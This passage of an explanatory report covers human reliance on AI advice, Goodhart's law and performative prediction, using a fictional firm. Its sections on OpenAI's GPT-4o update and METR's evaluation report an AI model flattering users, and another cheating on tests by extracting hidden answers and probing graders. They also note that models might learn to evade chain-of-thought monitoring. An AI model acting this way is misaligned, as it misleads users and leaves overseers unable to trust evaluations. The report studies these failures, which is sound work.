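This is positive when *p* is above 15/40, or 37.5%. So an AI that is wrong more often than right could still raise average accuracy, because people got fewer than half of these puzzles right on their own and didn't always follow the AI.

The break-even point rises with people's own ability. Participants in the third experiment who received payment and feedback got 64% of puzzles right without the chatbot, 81% when it was available and right, and 45.5% when it was available and wrong. Right answers from the chatbot therefore raised accuracy by about 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 19, so the AI would have to be right more than about 53% of the time to help them. This figure is rough because each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it shows why a firm shouldn't apply the 37.5% break-even point to its best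 staff.

Average accuracy also counts every question equally, but some mistakes cost a firm more than others. Suppose the questions the AI gets wrong have *k* times as much money at stake as the ones it gets right. Access then pays only if 25*p* > 15*k*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 15*k*/(25 + 15*k*).

| Stakes of the questions the AI gets wrong, relative to the others | How often the AI must be right |
|---|---|
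| Equal | More than 37.5% |
| 10 times as high | More than 86% |
| 50 times as high | More than 97% |

An AI that is right 95% of the time would raise average accuracy by 23 points but still lose money in the last case. Stakes could plausibly differ this much in supplier-risk decisions. The system has plenty of data on ordinary late deliveries, where a mistake means a few phone calls for Tarn, but little on a collapse that would stop production for three months and cost €250,000.

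Overconfidence adds to the damage. A manager who is 65% sure that Brill will survive the year may keep a few weeks' worth of spare thermostats. If a chatbot's explanation raises her confidence to 77%, she may decide she doesn't need them. If Brill then fails, Tarn will have no spare thermostats to use.

### Three hundred managers and one share price

Most business decisions depend on forecasts, which, unlike the answer to a puzzle, can't be checked when they are made. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia.

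*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment in which each manager saw a chart of a share's recent prices and privately forecast its price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some managers to discuss the share in small groups and others to consult ChatGPT alone. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

Both groups had started with similar expectations. On average, managers who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11, and those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the forecasts made after consulting ChatGPT were less accurate than the same managers' original ones, while discussion had improved accuracy. Managers who used ChatGPT also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence. This sign is imperfect because a manager may have copied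 a precise number from the chatbot.

The experiment is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT made managers more optimistic than their colleagues did, because the researchers randomly assigned a large number of people. It is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT makes forecasts worse. All 300 managers predicted the same share price, so the experiment has only one outcome against which to test accuracy. If both groups started from the same average forecast, ChatGPT would have looked like the better adviser had Nvidia's share price finished more than about $1.50 above that average.

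Some evidence suggests the optimism will recur. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked language models to forecast short-term returns from past returns and price charts. The returns of individual shares tend to reverse, but the models forecast that recent trends would continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic overall, and their forecast ranges were too narrow. A model with these tendencies would probably raise its forecast when given a chart like Nvidia's, which had been climbing steeply.

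The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also had no live market data, so the result can't be extended to AI forecasting systems that gather current news before answering. Some of these systems now compete with strong human forecasters.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that managers accepted the chatbot's advice because its authoritative tone and detailed answers reassured them. In their account, managers who talked with peers instead heard doubts and didn't want to look naive in front of the others. Both explanations are plausible, but a comparison of two groups can't separate them. No group reconsidered without discussion or ChatGPT, so some of the difference may reflect the benefits of discussion rather than harm from ChatGPT.

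### Penalties for overruling the software

A manager also has to think about how a decision will look to her boss. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment on this by researchers at ESMT Berlin and the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management. Participants acting as decision-makers received an AI recommendation and either followed it or used their own judgement. Other participants, acting as their managers, then set their bonuses.

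The managers paid lower bonuses to people who had departed from the AI's recommendation, even when this led to a better result. According to the universities' press release, distributed by ResponseSource, decision-makers responded by relying too heavily on the AI, and decisions got worse. The release doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the penalty, so it is better evidence that managers can penalise people this way than of how much the penalty matters in real firms.

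Even a moderate penalty can make deferring the best choice for an employee who thinks the software is probably wrong. Suppose Tarn's purchasing manager earns a €1,000 bonus if a decision turns out well, but loses €400 whenever she overrules the software, whatever the result. After phoning Brill, she thinks there is a 65% chance that the software's recommendation is wrong. If she overrules it, she can expect €250, which is €650 from the bonus less the €400 penalty. If she follows it, she can expect €350.

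More generally, if *q* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *B* is the bonus and *c* is the penalty, overruling pays her only if

*qB* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*B*, or *q* > ½ + *c*/(2*B*)

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, Tarn wants her to overrule the software whenever *q* is above 50%. With these bonuses, she will do so only when it is above 70%. When *q* is between 50% and 70%, she follows advice she believes is probably wrong, and Tarn loses the benefit of her phone call. The bonuses cause this, not laziness or awe of the software, so training her to think more critically would make no difference.

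A firm can create this problem without offering a bonus. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which a recommendation becomes a default that people prefer not to depart from. Its examples are a judge who is reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment of a defendant and a doctor who fears the consequences of deviating from the recommended procedure. If Brill fails after the purchasing manager overruled a warning, everyone will know it was her decision, whereas if she followed a reassuring score, she can blame the score.

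Workplaces can also discourage people from following AI advice. For a field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers to sort images into categories. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change the answer. A human resources specialist rated the workers, and the best could return for double the pay. When the specialist saw only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer 30.5% of the time. When the specialist could also see how often they switched, they switched 26.2% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

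The workers knew that the specialist was instructed to judge them only on their likely future accuracy with the same AI, but they still seem to have feared that relying on it would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement. That fear had some basis, because when Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

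The two experiments' results may differ because the evaluators saw different things. To follow the AI, Almog's workers had to abandon an answer they had already given, which can look like weak judgement. In the ESMT experiment, people who used their own judgement had to reject a recommendation, which can look reckless. If so, the order in which a firm's software shows a recommendation and records a person's view could affect whether its staff defer to AI too much or too little.

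*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that firms can't cure over-reliance on AI just by improving the AI or training its users, because how firms reward people is part of the cause. It tested a bonus for independent thinking that depended on how confident the AI was, which targeted over-reliance better than a fixed bonus. But the confidence-based bonus could also make people rely less on the AI when it was clearly better than they were.

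### Better software, less effort

People may also check less because checking takes effort and the software is usually right. Dell'Acqua studied this in an earlier experiment with 181 professional recruiters, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job that required strong mathematical ability. The applications used data on real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could check each decision against the person's measured mathematical ability.

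Some recruiters worked without AI. Others received recommendations from one of two algorithms, which were right about 75% and 85% of the time, or from a benchmark that was always right. They knew what accuracy to expect and had practice rounds with feedback before the part that counted.

Recruiters using an algorithm that was 85% accurate judged applicants less accurately than recruiters using one that was 75% accurate. The recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent longer on each application, were less likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically, and got better at working with the algorithm. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

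Dell'Acqua explains this with a model of effort. As a simplified example, suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter. Reading the whole application always reveals the right answer, but the effort subtracts 0.2, so reading is worth 0.8 to her. If an algorithm is right 75% of the time, following it is worth 0.75, so she reads instead and makes no mistakes. If it is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so she stops reading and makes mistakes in 15% of cases. The more accurate algorithm therefore leaves her better off but gives her employer worse decisions.

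The example assumes that people are very accurate when they try. Dell'Acqua makes the same assumption to keep the mathematics simple. If careful reading gave the right answer only 80% of the time, the recruiter would follow either algorithm, and the better one would produce better decisions. The experiment therefore matters most to firms whose staff can find information that the software doesn't have.

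It is also the closest evidence here on errors of omission. Recruiters had to click to reveal each part of an application, and those with the better algorithm put in less effort. A recruiter who leaves a section closed will miss whatever it contains. (Over years, people who stop checking may also lose the skill to do it, as a later section discusses.)

### Why deferring is often right

Statistical predictions often beat expert judgement, so a firm can also lose money by letting its managers overrule them. Government Executive's *Algorithms Make Better Hiring Decisions Than Humans* (2015) describes a study of 300,000 low-skilled service workers at 15 companies, where the average worker stayed 99 days. Workers stayed about two weeks longer, a 15% increase, when the company used an algorithm that scored applicants on an online test. When managers hired against its recommendations, the workers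 they chose left sooner.

Those managers might have been looking for something other than a long stay. But Danielle Li, one of the researchers, told Carrier Management (2015) that there was no statistical evidence that these exceptional hires did better on another measure of performance, and that in some cases they did worse.

Professionals can do just as badly when they overrule an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decided whether to release defendants on bail. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. A boss who penalises people for overruling software, as in the ESMT experiment, may therefore have good reason. If most overrides are mistakes, one that turns out well may have been lucky. But penalising every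 override also discourages the minority of people who know something useful.

People's reluctance to use a good algorithm is called *algorithm aversion*. A 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, cited by Shaw and Nave, found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. This can make decisions worse, because even an excellent algorithm makes mistakes, and the person who takes over may make more. But people don't dislike algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in direct comparisons that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from another person.

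A manager can also overrule a good algorithm for years without distrusting it, because she never finds out that she was wrong. De Véricourt and Gurkan of ESMT Berlin (2023) argue that decision-makers lack opportunities to learn how good a machine is unless they continually take its advice into account. If Tarn's software recommends keeping a supplier and the manager drops it anyway, she never learns whether that supplier would have delivered on time.

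The studies of hiring and bail support deferring to software that predicts one outcome from many similar past cases, but they don't show that a manager should defer to a chatbot's opinion on a new question.

### When each error is likelier

Managers are more likely to defer too much when an AI's output looks equally good whether or not the AI is suited to the task. In an experiment by the consultancy BCG, people who used GPT-4 to develop ideas for new products did 40% better than those who worked without it. When they used it on a business problem outside its abilities, they did 23% worse. Newer models can do much more than GPT-4, but fluent answers still don't help users judge where a model's abilities end.

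Time pressure makes it harder to recover from wrong advice. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. These people didn't follow wrong answers more often than those with unlimited time (72% compared with 75%), but when they rejected one, they were less likely to find the right answer themselves. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got only 12% of answers right when it was wrong, compared with 33% for people working without it. Good advice still helped, since these frequent users got 71% right when the chatbot was right. A firm that adopts AI to speed up decisions should therefore expect larger gains when the AI is right and less chance of correcting it when it is wrong.

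Some people also defer more than others. In the three experiments combined, participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who enjoyed thinking problems through or scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to. As Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) points out, the people keenest to use AI may be the least likely to question it. Firms often let enthusiasts try new software first, and their reports may make it look more reliable than it is.

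Managers are more likely to miss a problem that an AI system fails to flag when the system has been right for a long time and problems are rare, because they then have the least reason to keep checking for themselves. Such omissions are harder to question than wrong advice because the manager sees nothing to disagree with. The risk also depends on whether anyone is still responsible for looking for problems.

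Managers are more likely to reject good advice from an AI system when they have just seen the system fail, when colleagues can see how often they rely on it, or when they dislike the answer. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes research on managers who could use an algorithm to rate their staff. When they disliked a result, they began to question how the algorithm had reached it. Letting them adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use the algorithm when it gave someone a low rating.

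The same manager can trust software too much when it supports his plan and too little when it doesn't. Suppose Tarn's sales director wants to raise the price of the kettle. He may accept a simulated loss of 3% of customers without question, but ask how the model works if it predicts 9%. If he has only the high figures checked, he will correct the errors that count against his plan and keep the ones that favour it.

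## What happens when a measure becomes a target

When firms use a measure to pick a winner or hand out a reward, they can favour flattering errors, often without meaning to, like the sales director who has only the unwelcome forecasts checked. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to lose its link with the goal once people or systems select or optimise for the proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once "pressure is placed upon" them for control purposes. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

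### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that often occur together.

In the *regressional* form, choosing by an imperfect proxy also favours options whose scores are too high. If Tarn picks the highest-scoring of 20 possible suppliers, that supplier is probably good, but luck probably raised its score too, so its deliveries will tend to be worse than the score suggested.

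In the *extremal* form, the proxy tracks the goal within the usual range but not outside it. For example, Tarn may find that among thermostat makers who quote €4 to €6, the cheaper ones are better run, but a maker who quotes €2 may be skipping the safety tests.

In the *causal* form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Customers who register a kettle's warranty often buy from Tarn again, because people who like the brand do both. If Tarn pays customers to register, registrations will rise but repeat purchases will not. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length, and a model trained to score well with that grader will then write longer answers that are no better.

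In the *adversarial* form, someone with other goals manipulates the measure. If Tarn pays its salespeople for orders booked by 31 December, they can persuade shops to order kettles in December and send them back in January.

These problems have different remedies. Tarn can correct the lucky supplier's score with arithmetic, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as the easiest to beat. Tarn can test the warranty scheme by offering the payment to a random half of its customers, but neither step would stop the salespeople.

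### The best of a thousand simulations

The regressional form affects every firm that simulates many options and picks the top one. Suppose each option has a true value *V*, and the simulation adds an independent error *E*, so that the score is *S* = *V* + *E*. Both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Since *V* and *E* have the same distribution, a high score is no more likely to come from one than from the other. Their expected values given the score are therefore equal, and because they add up to *S*, each is *S*/2. With other variances the rule is

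expected *V* = *S* × variance of *V* / (variance of *V* + variance of *E*)

The highest-scoring of 20 options scores 2.64 on average and is worth half that, 1.32. With 1,000 options, the average top score rises to 4.58 and the option's worth to 2.29. The gap between the forecast and the result therefore grows from 1.32 to 2.29, even though the simulation is the same and is right on average about any single option.

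Suppose one unit is €10,000 of profit and launching a new kettle design costs Tarn €20,000. If Tarn simulates 20 designs, the best shows a profit of €26,400 before the launch cost. Tarn launches it, earns €13,200 on average and so loses €6,800. If Tarn simulates 1,000 designs, the best shows €45,800 and earns €22,900 on average, which leaves €2,900 after the launch cost. The longer search found a better kettle, but anyone who budgeted from the simulation would have expected €25,800 to be left.

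A firm may also want to compare the winner's forecast with the true value of the best option available. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes this gap from the first. The best of the 1,000 designs is really worth about 3.24, so the winning forecast of 4.58 exceeds it by 1.34. Tarn also gives up 0.95 by launching a design worth 2.29, because it can't tell which one is best.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to this disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are equally good, and the chosen option's estimate is on average too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error. The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value. It is 0.54 if each option is better than the next by one standard deviation, and 0.21 if the gap is two standard deviations.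 The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for those two cases, but Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) traced the low figures to a mistake in the simulation used to calculate them.

Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards what options of that kind usually achieve, which in Tarn's case means halving the score. This shrinks the forecasts without changing the ranking if every estimate is equally noisy, but the ranking can change if some are noisier than others. Suppose a familiar design scores 2 with an error variance of 1, and a strange one scores 3 with an error variance of 4. After the adjustment, the familiar design scores 1.0 and the strange one 0.6. Simulated customers seem least reliable on products unlike anything people have discussed online, so a firm that ranks ideas by raw score will tend to favour those products.

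The winner's curse can arise with only one option if the firm adopts it only when the test looks good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that does harm equal to the standard deviation of the test's noise. Suppose the change costs Tarn €10,000 a year and the test's noise has a standard deviation of €10,000. The test will show a gain only about one time in six, but when it does, the apparent gain will average about €5,300, and Tarn would adopt the harmful change and record it as a success.

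### Rare, enormous errors

Halving the score works because errors that follow a bell curve are rarely very large. If the errors have a *heavy tail*, they are occasionally enormous, and a longer search can make the choice worse.

Suppose one in 1,000 of Tarn's simulations has a bug, perhaps a misplaced decimal point, that adds between 100 and 10,000 to the score. If any simulation in the batch has a bug, the design it simulates wins. Bugs are equally likely in simulations of good and bad designs, so the winner's true value is zero on average.

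| Designs simulated | True value of the winner, no bugs | True value of the winner, rare bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 10,000 designs, Tarn would do about as well choosing at random. A person would notice a score of 5,000 but could mistake smaller errors of the same kind for a promising product. Even if 1,000 checked simulations had no bugs, the rule of three would still allow a bug rate of up to 3 in 1,000, three times the rate in the table.

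Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors in a score are independent of true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as a firm demands higher and higher scores, the expected value of the options that pass falls back to the average of all options. If the errors have a light enough tail and true values have no upper limit, the expected value keeps rising.

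Harder selection can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found cases in which the top scorers' true values fall as their scores rise. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, where very large misses are more common than a bell curve predicts, they suggest that a firm whose measure has a correlation of 0.9 with its goal should select no more narrowly than the top 49% of options, and even with a correlation of 0.99, no more narrowly than the top 14%. These limits are far too strict for bell-curve errors, so the right limit depends on how heavy the tail is. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that developers use to score AI answers and found results consistent with light tails, so a firm should check for heavy tails rather than assume them. It can do this by comparing past forecasts with outcomes, with attention to the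 few largest misses.

### When one model both chooses and checks

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how a firm can check a forecast before acting on it and still miss that it is inflated. The paper's example is software that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. A model predicts each person's chances in each city, the software chooses the assignments, and a model then estimates how many more people will find jobs.

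The team built artificial data that closely resembled a real programme but in which no assignment could beat random placement. The usual method still produced estimated gains of about 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Those gains may still be real. After seeing the critique, one of the original research groups confirmed improvements with a sounder method.

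Many analysts split their data to avoid this problem, using one half to choose and the other to evaluate. This removes the effect of chance patterns found in only one half, but not a bias that both halves share, such as the error from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The software then picks the people and cities for which the line is too high, and the second model makes the same error. Of 55 papers that Bastani and colleagues found in a leading management journal, 53 evaluated their proposals with a model in this way.

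Their preferred check needs decisions that someone made at random. Suppose Tarn once sent a discount to a random half of its customers and set some of the records aside. If new software now recommends who should get a discount, Tarn can find the customers in those records whose random assignment matched the software's recommendation and see what they bought. Tarn then doesn't need a model to estimate what would have happened. But matches become rare when there are many options. With 50 offers, only about one customer in 50 would match.

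### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In 2025 OpenAI relied partly on users' approval to train, and then to test, an update to GPT-4o, at that time a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what followed. Part of the training was *reinforcement learning*, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was a reasonable proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

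OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A change of weights can do this abruptly. In an invented example, an honest answer earns 8 from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering one earns 6 and 9. If users' approval has weight *w*, training favours honesty as long as

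8(1 − *w*) + 5*w* > 6(1 − *w*) + 9*w*

which holds only when *w* is below one third. Raising the weight from 30% to 40% makes flattery the better answer, although no score has changed. The real update also altered how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI has not said how much of the effect came from the buttons.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and it launched the update.

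The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports that ChatGPT had praised an absurd business idea and endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on all of these. Anthropic's tests in the same year missed faults partly because they were noisy, so more questions could have helped, but a larger A/B test at OpenAI would only have given stronger evidence that people enjoyed the flattery. The testers' unease was vague, but it did not depend on user ratings.

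Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, considers the company's biggest mistake to be giving its test results more weight than these impressions. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, so outsiders cannot tell how many good launches a testers' veto would have stopped.

OpenAI promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to run trials with volunteers before some launches and to publish fuller notes on each update's known limitations. According to Georgetown Law, by late July 2025 it had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification.

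### Tests that AI models learn to pass

Developers train AI models to score well on tests, and customers choose models by their scores, so the tests are targets too. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On others it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests used to mark its work.

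METR normally counts cheating as failure. It also calculated what would happen if it didn't.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Excluding the runs in which the model cheated removed all the data on several of the long tasks METR learns most from. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied.

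A manager who wants finished software should prefer the first row, because a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is no use to her. That row still overstates the model's performance if some cheating went undetected. Someone who wants to know what the model can do can't rely on it, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it without cheating.

A test can also be faulty from the start, and the faults matter more as scores rise. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of AI programming. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks taken from real software projects. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice. Leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public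 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had audited the tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the set), and experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Some broken tasks reject correct solutions because their tests require details that the instructions never mention, and others accept incomplete solutions because their tests are too weak. If 30% are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests probably don't explain all of that, since the engineers named them as the main fault in only 9.4% of the set. Some models may have guessed the unstated details or been trained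 on the original code.

The broken tasks hardly affected comparisons when the best model passed 23% of the tasks. Once the best model passes 80%, they may account for most of the remaining failures, and a new model that scores three points higher may only be better at guessing what a test's author had in mind.

### Staff who pad their AI use

Some employers have made AI use itself a target. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and ranked staff by their use of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that AI models process. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* cites a Financial Times report that some employees responded by having AI agents do unnecessary work. Fortune (2026) also describes employees using trivial tasks to climb the rankings. The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* reports that a Meta employee created a leaderboard,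 since taken down, with titles such as "Cache Wizard". By the end of October, WOAI's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing" Padding Their Ai Usage* (2026) reported that Amazon had told staff to stop.

A few quotations from employees can't show how common the padding is. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has better data, from a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many more people tried the assistant, which was presumably the aim. But the number of queries per person clustered at 200, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. Some of the repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer.

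The company later revised the scheme and lowered the target to 100. Some branches made the change before others, so the researchers could compare them. The change reduced the number of queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. If 31% of queries were still repeated or off-task just before the change, then out of every 100 queries, about 27 of those 31 disappeared, along with about three of the other 69. The researchers could not distinguish the fall in useful queries from zero.

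Monthly sales among sales staff rose by 7%, which is harder to explain by time saved. Even at a minute each, 100 fewer queries would free less than two hours a month, or roughly 1% of a working month. The higher target may have distracted people in other ways, or the 7% estimate may be too high. Either way, the company's dashboard would have shown a worse result, because AI use had fallen by almost a third.

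### JPMorgan's new risk model

A firm can also meet a target by changing how it calculates the measure. *Value at risk* (VaR) is a model's estimate of the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Banks set limits on it to stop traders taking too much risk. In January 2012 the Chief Investment Office of JPMorgan Chase, a large US bank, was over its limit because of a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank brought in a new VaR model that roughly halved the office's reported risk, which ended the breach without reducing the position. The traders then added to the position. The bank returned to an earlier model in May, and its losses on the trades eventually exceeded $6 billion.

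Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of change *metric manipulation*, and compare it to a teacher altering grades, which does nothing for what pupils have learned. People at JPMorgan had argued that the old model overstated the risk, and a bank must be free to replace a bad model. But if reported VaR halves and the limit stays the same, traders can hold about twice as much of the same assets. A bank that had changed the model in good faith could have recalculated the limit too, or applied the old model alongside the new one until the new one had a record. (A later section covers how banks compare VaR with actual losses.)

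### Managing with measures anyway

Firms still have to measure something. General Motors can't judge 18,000 suppliers by instinct, and managers who overruled hiring scores have often made worse choices than the scores recommended. Even the 200-query target got people to try new software.

A proxy can stay useful for years if the firm doesn't optimise for it too strongly. Tarn's supplier score may be adequate for deciding which ten suppliers to phone but poor for choosing the best of 1,000. A proxy also lasts longer if faking a good result is harder than achieving one. Cash from kettles that shoppers have bought is harder to fake than a December order. A target does little harm when the easiest way to improve the measure also serves the goal, as when a factory reduces its electricity bill by switching off idle machines.

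When these conditions fail, firms can combine several measures, rotate them or keep one secret. There is little field evidence on how well these approaches work, so the case for each is based mostly on reasoning.

*Combining* measures helps if their errors are independent. If Tarn averages two simulations of each design, each as noisy as before but with unrelated errors, the top-scoring design of 1,000 is worth 2.65 on average instead of 2.29, and its score overstates its value by 1.32 instead of 2.29. Averaging does little about rare bugs, because an enormous error can still put a design on top after being halved. Taking the lower of the two scores is safer here, since a bug would have to inflate both scores for the same design, which has about a 0.1% chance of happening anywhere in 1,000 designs. Neither method works if both simulations use the same language model and make the same mistakes.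 Adding a measure can also make things worse, as OpenAI found when users' approval diluted a better signal.

Rotating measures can make faking unprofitable. Suppose Tarn offers Brill a €1,000 bonus for a good score. Faking one measure costs Brill €300, while genuine improvement costs €800 and raises every measure. The table shows what Brill gains if Tarn uses one known measure, or picks one of four at random after the year ends.

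| Brill's choice | One known measure | One of four, drawn afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fake one measure | €700 | −€50 |
| Fake all four | −€200 | −€200 |
| Improve | €200 | €200 |

Tarn has to draw each year's measure after Brill has acted. If Tarn announces the measure in advance, Brill will fake that one. Rotation also fails if faking is cheap enough. At €100 a measure, Brill could fake all four and keep €600. Tarn should keep recording all four measures every year so that it can compare one year with the next.

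*Withholding* means keeping a measure that nobody benefits from improving. METR praises OpenAI for not training its models against their *chain of thought*, the text a model produces while working through a problem. If training punished suspicious reasoning, a model might learn to leave it out of the text and still misbehave. Because OpenAI avoids this training, its staff can check the text for signs of misbehaviour. METR adds that it could become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

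A withheld measure has to stay secret, but GPT-5.6 Sol obtained tests that METR had hidden from it. Even if nobody cheats, a withheld measure becomes less reliable with repeated use. If Tarn rejects one forecasting model after another until one passes its secret test, that model will have passed partly by luck, like the best of 1,000 kettle designs. OpenAI's new tests for sycophancy will also become targets if the company retrains a blocked model until it passes.

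## How errors feed back and spread

People distort a measure on purpose when they benefit from doing so. A firm can also distort its own evidence unintentionally, by acting on a prediction. If Tarn cuts its orders from Brill because Brill looks weak, Brill becomes weaker, and Tarn's software then learns from the records of a weak supplier.

### Scores that come true

Perdomo and colleagues set out a theory of this effect in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is *performative* if using it changes the outcomes it predicts. Most machine learning assumes a fixed source of data and looks for the model with the lowest average error on it. In the performative case, the data depend on which model the firm uses. If D(θ) is the data that results from using model θ, the model's *performative risk* is

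PR(θ) = average error of θ on D(θ)

Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the data that test them.

Suppose a supplier like Brill has an 8% chance of failing within a year if Tarn orders as usual, but a 30% chance if Tarn halves its orders, which it does whenever the risk score reaches 15%. The 20% score on Tarn's screen is then wrong, perhaps because of an unpaid bill that Brill was disputing. Tarn halves its orders, and over time 30% of the suppliers it treats this way fail. When the software refits itself to these results, the score rises to 30%. It now matches the record, so comparing forecasts with outcomes will not reveal the original mistake. If the score had started at 8%, Tarn would have kept ordering as usual, 8% of such suppliers would have failed, and that score would have matched the record too.

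Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Here, the 8% and 30% scores are both stable. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. A correct forecast of a probability *q* has an average squared error of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.07 for the 8% score and 0.21 for the 30% score, so the 8% score has the lower risk.

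Tarn can't see this in its records. As *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains, stability concerns the data that a model's own use produced, while optimality requires comparing it with the data that other decisions would have produced. Refitting can also lead to a poor model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge on the one with the highest performative risk.

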